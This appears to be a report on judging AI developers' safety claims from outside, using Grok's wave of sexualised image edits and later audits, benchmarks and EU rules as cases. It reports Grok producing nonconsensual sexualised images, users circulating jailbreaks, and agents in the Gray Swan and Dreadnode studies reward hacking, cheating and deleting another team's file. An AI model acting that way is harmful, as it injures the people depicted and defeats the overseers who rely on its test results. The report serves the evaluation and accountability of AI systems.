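The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, or 41% of the images it posted, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 3 million in eleven days, or 65%. Chance explains almost none of the gap between these percentages, since a random sample of 20,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The newspaper counted only images of women and meant its estimate to be conservative, while the Center included men and children and treated all revealing swimwear as sexual.

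The newspaper used two AI models, one to find images of women and one to classify those images as sexual or not. Journalists checked a selection by hand, but the article gives no error rates. The missing error rates matter less here than they would for a rare harm, because about two in five images were true cases.

None of the peak figures measured consent, so a woman who asked Grok to edit a photo of herself to show her in a bikini would count in all of them. Most users were probably not editing photos of themselves, since AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

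The figure for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, not the minimum, and the Center's definition of a sexualised image may be broader than the legal definition of abuse material.

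### Why the ban can't take credit for the January fall

AI Forensics' two figures are the only before-and-after comparison of Grok's public output in which the same group apparently used the same definition both times. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall from 53% to under 10%, because the margin of error would have been about 6 points even if the January sample had contained only 100 images.

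The timing of the second measurement is a bigger problem, because AI Forensics took it on January 13 and 14, before X announced the ban or as it did so. AI Forensics thought the fall suggested that X had introduced some safeguards, and X may well have switched them on a few days early. But X had already restricted the feature to paying users, which had raised the share of images made by verified users from 22% to virtually 100%.

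A change of that size could account for much of the fall by itself. Suppose that before the restriction, 20% of paying users' images showed people in minimal attire, compared with 62% of everyone else's. The overall share would have been 53%, and removing the non-paying users would have cut it to 20% with no new safeguard. The 20% and 62% are invented. Paying users may instead have had the higher share, in which case the safeguards did more than the raw figures suggest. Comparing paying users' images from December and mid-January would settle the question, but AI Forensics did not report that comparison.

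Other things changed too. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and Musk warned the next day that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. The craze, which began with a celebrity's joke, might also have faded by itself within two weeks.

The share also doesn't reflect how many images Grok was making. If paying users had carried on as before, the restriction would have cut the total number of images by 78%. Combined with the fall in the share, that would mean at least 96% fewer images of people in minimal attire. This estimate is rough because some users may have subscribed to keep their access and others may have lost interest.

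### Reporters' tests of the chatbot

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and Britain submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexual or humiliating poses. They invented backstories for the subjects and often told Grok that the subject had not consented. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, they had also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every prompt when given the same or nearly identical ones.

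Between the two rounds, Grok's success rate on these requests fell by about 14 percentage points. With samples this small, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. That interval is too narrow, because each reporter sent several prompts and some were follow-ups in the same conversation. The result is compatible with a modest improvement or none.

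Reuters also could not establish what caused any improvement. X and xAI did not answer when the reporters asked what had changed between the rounds. Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no response, returned a generic error or drew a different person. Some of these failures may have come from safeguards and others from ordinary faults.

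The tests are still strong evidence that, two weeks after X announced its ban, a person who openly said that the subject had not agreed could usually get a sexualised picture from the chatbot. The reporters did not see a comparable volume of such pictures from Grok's public account, which suggests that the ban applied to the account and largely did not affect other ways of using Grok.

### What continued in February and March

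The Delft researchers used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times for five weeks, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them. Qwen3.5, a language model that reads text and images, examined the 50,041 conversations whose images were still online and flagged 2,643. One researcher reviewed every flag and confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

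The human review removed the false flags, which were 42% of the total, but could not recover cases the model had missed. To check for missed cases, three researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. The model's published sensitivity of about 98% implies roughly one miss. Fontana and colleagues' conclusion that missed cases were probably few is too optimistic, because the full dataset has 18 unflagged conversations for every flagged one, while the sample had equal numbers. If one of the 100 unflagged conversations was a real case, the same rate across all 47,000 unflagged conversations would add about 470 cases and bring the estimate to 4%. Because this calculation relies on a single miss, the true number of missed cases could be anywhere from under 100 to more than 2,500.

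Another gap is that users or X had already removed the pictures from 1,436 conversations, and abusive pictures were probably more likely than others to be removed. If all the removed pictures had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8%.

The study includes only conversations in which Grok made an image, so it leaves out refusals. The 3% is therefore not the share of abusive requests that succeeded. It could be the same whether X's safeguards stopped nine in ten such requests or hardly any.

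Cases appeared throughout the five weeks. The daily rate was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%. A small group of people was responsible for much of it:

- 839 users made at least one confirmed request, out of about 20,000 who got Grok to make an image.
- 170 of them did so more than once, and they account for 56% of the cases.
- The nine most active account for 309 cases, or 20%.

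X could have prevented a fifth of the confirmed cases by banning those nine accounts at the start, if their owners had not returned. Because so few accounts produced so many of the cases, the overall rate is also less certain than the sample size suggests.

Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. They asked X for research access under EU law in late 2025, but X refused. They then collected the data in a way that probably broke X's rules.

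### Other garments, other products

After the ban, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Delft cases show a similar pattern. About 60% involved making clothes more revealing, and 54% involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit or latex. Only 5% involved changing someone's clothes for swimwear. (One conversation can fall into several categories.)

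This is what one would expect if a safeguard was better at detecting bikinis than sexualisation. It doesn't show how many users switched from one garment to another, because there is no matching breakdown for December and the study excludes the bikini requests that Grok refused. It suggests that a filter should compare the finished picture with the original photograph, because many of the requests look innocent in isolation, such as opening two shirt buttons or copying a costume from a second picture.

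X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, so misuse could also move there. The company can observe this displacement, but outsiders mostly can't. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians. It did not report how it had selected the conversations, so the result doesn't show how common such content was. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed a Wired investigation that had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of the deepfakes may have been months old, so they are stronger evidence of a failure to remove existing images than of a failure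 to prevent new ones.

If users move from X to the Grok app, fewer people may see the images they make, because the app does not publish them automatically. But the images from Grok's own service were far more explicit than those on X, and anyone can post them elsewhere.

The number of sexualised images made in private could easily be large. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) cites company filings that put the monthly users of Grok's AI features at about 117 million in March 2026. If 1% of them made one such image a week in private, the total would be about 5 million a month. The 1% is invented, and nobody outside the company can say whether it is too high or too low.

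### The company's account

xAI repeatedly answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies". By November the company, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, had become more forthcoming. In a statement that Silverman quotes at length, it blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and said that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. It added that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterwards.

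The claim about circumvention does not fit AI Forensics' finding that simple, direct requests were enough on X in December. It may better fit later misuse of the app and website, since the Virginia lawsuit describes users openly trading jailbreaks. Whether the company acted promptly depends on when the count starts. X restricted the feature eight or nine days after Musk's post, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day. The statement gives no failure rate from before or after the changes, so outsiders cannot check how well the classifiers work.

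X and xAI together sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such reports in December and 220,234 in January, a rise of 88%. Oregon cites the increase as evidence of weak safeguards, but better detection would also produce more reports, so these counts can't replace outside measurements of the fix. According to Oregon's complaint, fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI had submitted since 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

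### What regulators have concluded

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), called the January ban "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened three days earlier. In the US, 35 attorneys general said on January 26 that the changes were not enough, according to MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026). One of their demands, listed in the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), was that the company eliminate the images Grok had already made.

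That demand addresses existing images, which people can keep seeing long after a ban has stopped new ones. Silverman reports that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate identified were still public on X at least a week later.

The UK and EU rules applied most clearly to Grok's public account, where X had already acted, and least clearly to the products it had left unrestricted. Ofcom said in February that the law limited its reach over standalone chatbots and that its investigation did not include xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). AI Forensics noted in January that the EU's Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's app and website.

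Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Ofcom planned its own audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts it controlled. The audit covers much the same weeks as the Delft study, so its results would be a useful check on that study. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on October 14, does not include the audit's results. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding. It promised another update later in the year.

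The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and had not reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, so there is no official estimate from before the scandal to compare with later figures.

Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on November 23 under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that X's January announcement was misleading because people could still make such images on the app and website, and that limiting the feature to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". These claims are unproven, and Rankin notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations, so they add little independent evidence to the measurements journalists and researchers had already published.

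### How far the abuse fell

Grok's public output of sexualised images on X fell sharply in January. The number of images dropped after X limited the image feature to subscribers, the share showing people in minimal clothing fell by more than 80%, and Reuters saw no new surge later that month.

Abuse of real people continued on X at least until late March, almost certainly at a lower rate than at the peak. If the Delft figure of 3% represented no improvement, at most about one in 13 of the sexualised images that The New York Times counted could have been requested edits of real people. Even if the true Delft rate were 5.8%, the limit would be about one in seven. Proportions that low are hard to believe, because journalists and researchers described a wave made up largely of such edits.

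We don't know how much of the fall was due to X's ban, because the ban overlapped with the restriction to subscribers, the investigations and fading interest. The total across X, the app and the website is also unknown. The company could calculate it by applying one definition to all three from December onwards, but has not published such a figure. If enough people moved to the app, the total may have fallen much less than the public part.

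## Checking a developer's claim from outside

Few AI systems post their output in public as Grok does, so outsiders usually have to judge a developer's claim from complaints, their own tests, and any records the developer or a regulator shares with them.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Usual error | Legal and ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, sent on a schedule | Whether replies to the same requests have changed | The prompts differ from what real users ask | Terms of service often forbid attempts to get past safeguards |
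| Test accounts | What a certain kind of user, such as a teenager, gets from the real product | There are few accounts, and they have no real history | A false age or name usually breaks the terms |
| Samples of public outputs | How common visible abuse is | Private use and refusals are missing | Collecting posts may break the platform's rules, and the posts may show real victims |
| Surveys and incident reports | Harm that people noticed, on any service | Publicity changes how many people come forward | Victims have a right to privacy |
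| Official data access | Rates in the company's own records | The company decided what to record and how to label it | Data protection and trade secrets |
| Audit inside the company | Whether the published figures match the logs | The auditor may see only what the company chooses to show | Confidentiality agreements may restrict publication |

Researchers describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but disagree about what grey-box means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the records of a deployed system, such as logs and system prompts, without the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean limited access to the internals and the ability to retrain the model on new data. Logs matter far more than internals for measuring a mitigation, because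 somebody who has the whole model but no logs can't tell how often people misuse it.

Black-box testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, but they can measure a filter's effect if the developer lets them switch it off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists this as one form of black-box access. If 60 of 100 harmful requests succeed without the filter and 15 succeed with it, the filter stops 75% of the harmful answers the model would have given.

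A survey can reach people harmed through any company's model, so it can help to detect displacement. But when the harm is rare, mistaken answers can hide a real reduction, just as a grader's false flags can. If 20 of 10,000 respondents are real victims and 1% of the others wrongly report being harmed, halving the number of real victims lowers the count only from about 120 to about 110. Asking each apparent victim for the date, the service and the details would remove many of the mistakes.

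Incident collections usually don't record the total number of interactions, so they can't show how often failures occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents, gathered from software forums and similar sites. A language model sorted the complaints, and 3.4% are rated severe, but nobody verified the events. The site also charts the share of complaints at each severity level by month. A fall in the severe share can't show that a fix worked, because minor complaints may have grown faster. Such collections are more useful for finding failures that nobody was testing for.

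Careful test design avoids some of the ethical problems. Testers should use photographs only of adults who have agreed, as Reuters reporters did when they tested Grok. Nobody should request sexual images of children, because doing so may be a crime even as a test. When testing whether a model will help with weapons, testers can record whether it complied and then delete the instructions.

A company can use its terms of service to close the accounts of people who are checking its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours, meaning legal protection for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practices.

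### Designing a panel of prompts

A panel is a fixed set of requests that testers send to a product at regular intervals, such as every two weeks. Part of it should be public, so that others can judge whether the requests are sensible. The rest should be secret, because a developer could otherwise fix the product's responses to only the published requests, either deliberately or because those requests ended up in its training data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the Volkswagen scandal as an example of how companies can manipulate a test. Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

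In the invented results below, the developer's fix works much better on the published prompts.

| Share of requests that get a harmful reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed product, public prompts | 40% | 4% |
| Fixed product, secret prompts | 40% | 24% |
| Products that received no fix, secret prompts | 38% | 36% |

Failures fell by 90% on the public prompts but by only 40% on the secret ones. The comparison products also improved slightly, and after allowing for that, the fix reduced failures on the secret prompts by about 37%. Comparison products can reveal a change in the testers' grader, which would shift every product's score. They are less useful if their developers fix the same problem without announcing it.

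Once testers send a secret prompt, it is on the developer's servers, and the developer could recognize it or train on it. To reduce that risk, testers can use ordinary accounts, ask the developer to promise not to train on the prompts, and replace some of them each round. They should also run new prompts alongside the old ones at least once. Otherwise, easier new prompts could make the product look safer than before.

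Testers should use the same interface (website or API), country, system prompt, tools and memory settings in every run, and log the date and exact model version. A developer can change a filter without renaming the model, so frequent runs help show whether the replies changed when the developer says they did.

Running each prompt several times makes the results more precise, but extra runs cannot make up for having too few prompts. If a panel has P prompts and testers run each one R times, the variance of the average failure rate is

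variance = B / P + W / (P × R)

where B is how much the true failure rate varies between prompts, and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Suppose the failure rate is 20% and B and W are both 0.08. With 100 prompts run once each, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Running each prompt five times reduces it to 6 points, while using 500 different prompts once each costs the same and reduces it to 3.5. Repeated runs are more valuable for checking whether a particular jailbreak still works.

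A panel is more reliable if software can verify the outcome without a language model's judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for coding agents by planting shortcuts in their tasks and automatically detecting when an agent takes one. All of its tasks are public, so they would suit the public part of a panel better than the secret part.

Outsiders can run a controlled experiment if they can switch the mitigation on and off. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

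Four models cheated more when told not to. The study's 1,518 records work out to one run for each combination of model, exercise and instruction, so chance could explain some of those increases, but the overall fall in cheating is much too large to be due to chance.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to appear successful. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

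Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of cases and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, a fall of 71%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the uncertainty for Opus 5 is larger by the amount usual for a higher rate, the fall is between about 3 and 17 percentage points. Opus 5.5 very probably cheats less in these scenarios. But if Anthropic released a fix that halved Opus 5.5's rate, one rerun of the benchmark would probably not detect the improvement.

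The tracker doesn't show what caused a fall, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. It also has only one report per model release, so a filter a developer adds between releases would show up only if Gray Swan tested the model again. The scenarios are a challenge set, so 4.1% is not the share of real tasks in which Opus 5.5 cheats.

A public changelog helps readers notice when a benchmark has changed. The December 2 entry lists version 2.0 of the test for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.

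InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and keeps editorial control. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the best reward-hacking score.

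These ties don't show that the results are wrong. Gray Swan ranked an Nvidia model last for prompt injection despite their partnership, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Still, OpenAI's lead would be more convincing if an organisation without such ties repeated the test, which is difficult while the items are private.

### Publishing results with and without safeguards

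Outsiders usually get a model only after the developer has added safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore propose, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, that developers publish tests of each model with and without its safeguards. They use "pre-mitigation" to mean a version that refuses nothing, which is different from the version users had before a fix.

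It is useful to compare the new safeguards with both the old ones and no safeguards. Suppose testers get dangerous help in 80% of attempts without safeguards, 20% with the old safeguards and 10% with the new ones. The fix halved the rate, but somebody who got past the safeguards entirely would still get dangerous help in about 80% of attempts.

Bowen and colleagues found that only one of the six developers they surveyed had clearly published both kinds of result.

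| Developer and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version it did not define precisely | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | A brief test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

They also tested four models themselves. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge from harmless-looking chemistry questions, then asked 39 related questions in a dangerous form. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests, and the other three models with 10% to 15%. With only 39 questions, the 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from about 35% to 65%. GPT-4o was clearly worse, but the test is too small to rank the other three.

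One objection to the proposal is that a version of the model without refusals is dangerous to create and worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues answer that developers can restrict access to it and share sensitive results only with government agencies. This would protect the public from the model but leave most outsiders relying on a summary of the results.

Practice has only partly changed. In a late-2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's safety framework provides for an internal report on each safeguard's measured effectiveness and the remaining risk. The institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. OpenAI's August 2026 system card compared old and new models but gave no results for either without safeguards.

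### What European rules require

The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three of its articles concern whether mitigations work:

- Article 35 requires these companies to reduce serious risks through measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. It does not set a target rate or a method of measurement.
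- Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. If the result is not fully positive, the company must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month.
- Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks and judge whether mitigations work. It also gives qualifying researchers access to public data.

Article 40 is the most promising of the three for checking a specific claim, because researchers can choose their own definition and baseline. They have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. Access is not automatic, and X refused the Delft researchers' request. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law also doesn't cover many standalone AI products.

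The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign, covers the models themselves. An early draft, which Bowen and colleagues quote, would have required reports to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations. The final code, published in July 2025, asks signatories to test whether mitigations work as planned and how easily people can get around them.

With some exceptions, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to both the released model and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission or retaliate against good-faith testing. These terms would solve two of the main problems with secret panels. However, the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

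Published assessments have so far included little information about failure rates. X's annual risk reports did not assess Grok, and the US government's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards became public without figures. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without showing that fewer people were harmed.

### Audits inside the company

Among outsiders, only an auditor with access to the logs can draw a new sample of conversations from before and after the fix, label it, and compare the result with the published figure. The auditor should choose the dates and the sample, because if the company chooses the conversations, the auditor can check the labels but not whether the conversations are representative.

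Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception at the highest level, but nobody has the methods to do this yet. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state which model and safeguards their report covers and what changes would make it invalid.

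*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remained about the evaluators' independence. An industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has published minimum conditions for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises these conditions because their employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The conditions also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to keep its access to future models. A developer that cites an outside evaluator should therefore disclose who paid the evaluator, who chose it and who could delay or block publication.

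### A checklist for public claims

The table lists what a developer should publish when it claims that a mitigation worked. The examples continue the hypothetical phishing plan, and all the results are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Conversations in which the chatbot writes a usable phishing message, judged by published instructions |
| Denominator | Conversations on the website and app: 10 million a month before and 12 million after. Another 2 million a month from business customers are outside the sample |
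| Baseline and dates | The eight weeks to March 1, compared with four weeks from March 16. The filter's rollout began on March 2 and took two weeks |
| Absolute rates with 95% intervals | 0.100% before (0.082% to 0.123%) and 0.052% after (0.039% to 0.069%), or about 10,000 cases a month before and 6,200 after |
| Grader accuracy | The same grader caught 92% of known cases before and 91% after. Humans checked every flag |
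| Other changes in the period | A new sign-up check began on March 10. In a random holdout without the filter, the rate fell from 0.10% to 0.09% |
| Overblocking | Refusals of legitimate security-training requests rose from 0.3% to 0.4% |
| Checks for displacement | New rewordings succeed 20% of the time, down from 75%. Two other AI companies saw no unusual rise in phishing requests |
| Who verified it | An auditor that the developer paid but did not choose drew its own sample from the logs and estimated 0.055% after the fix |
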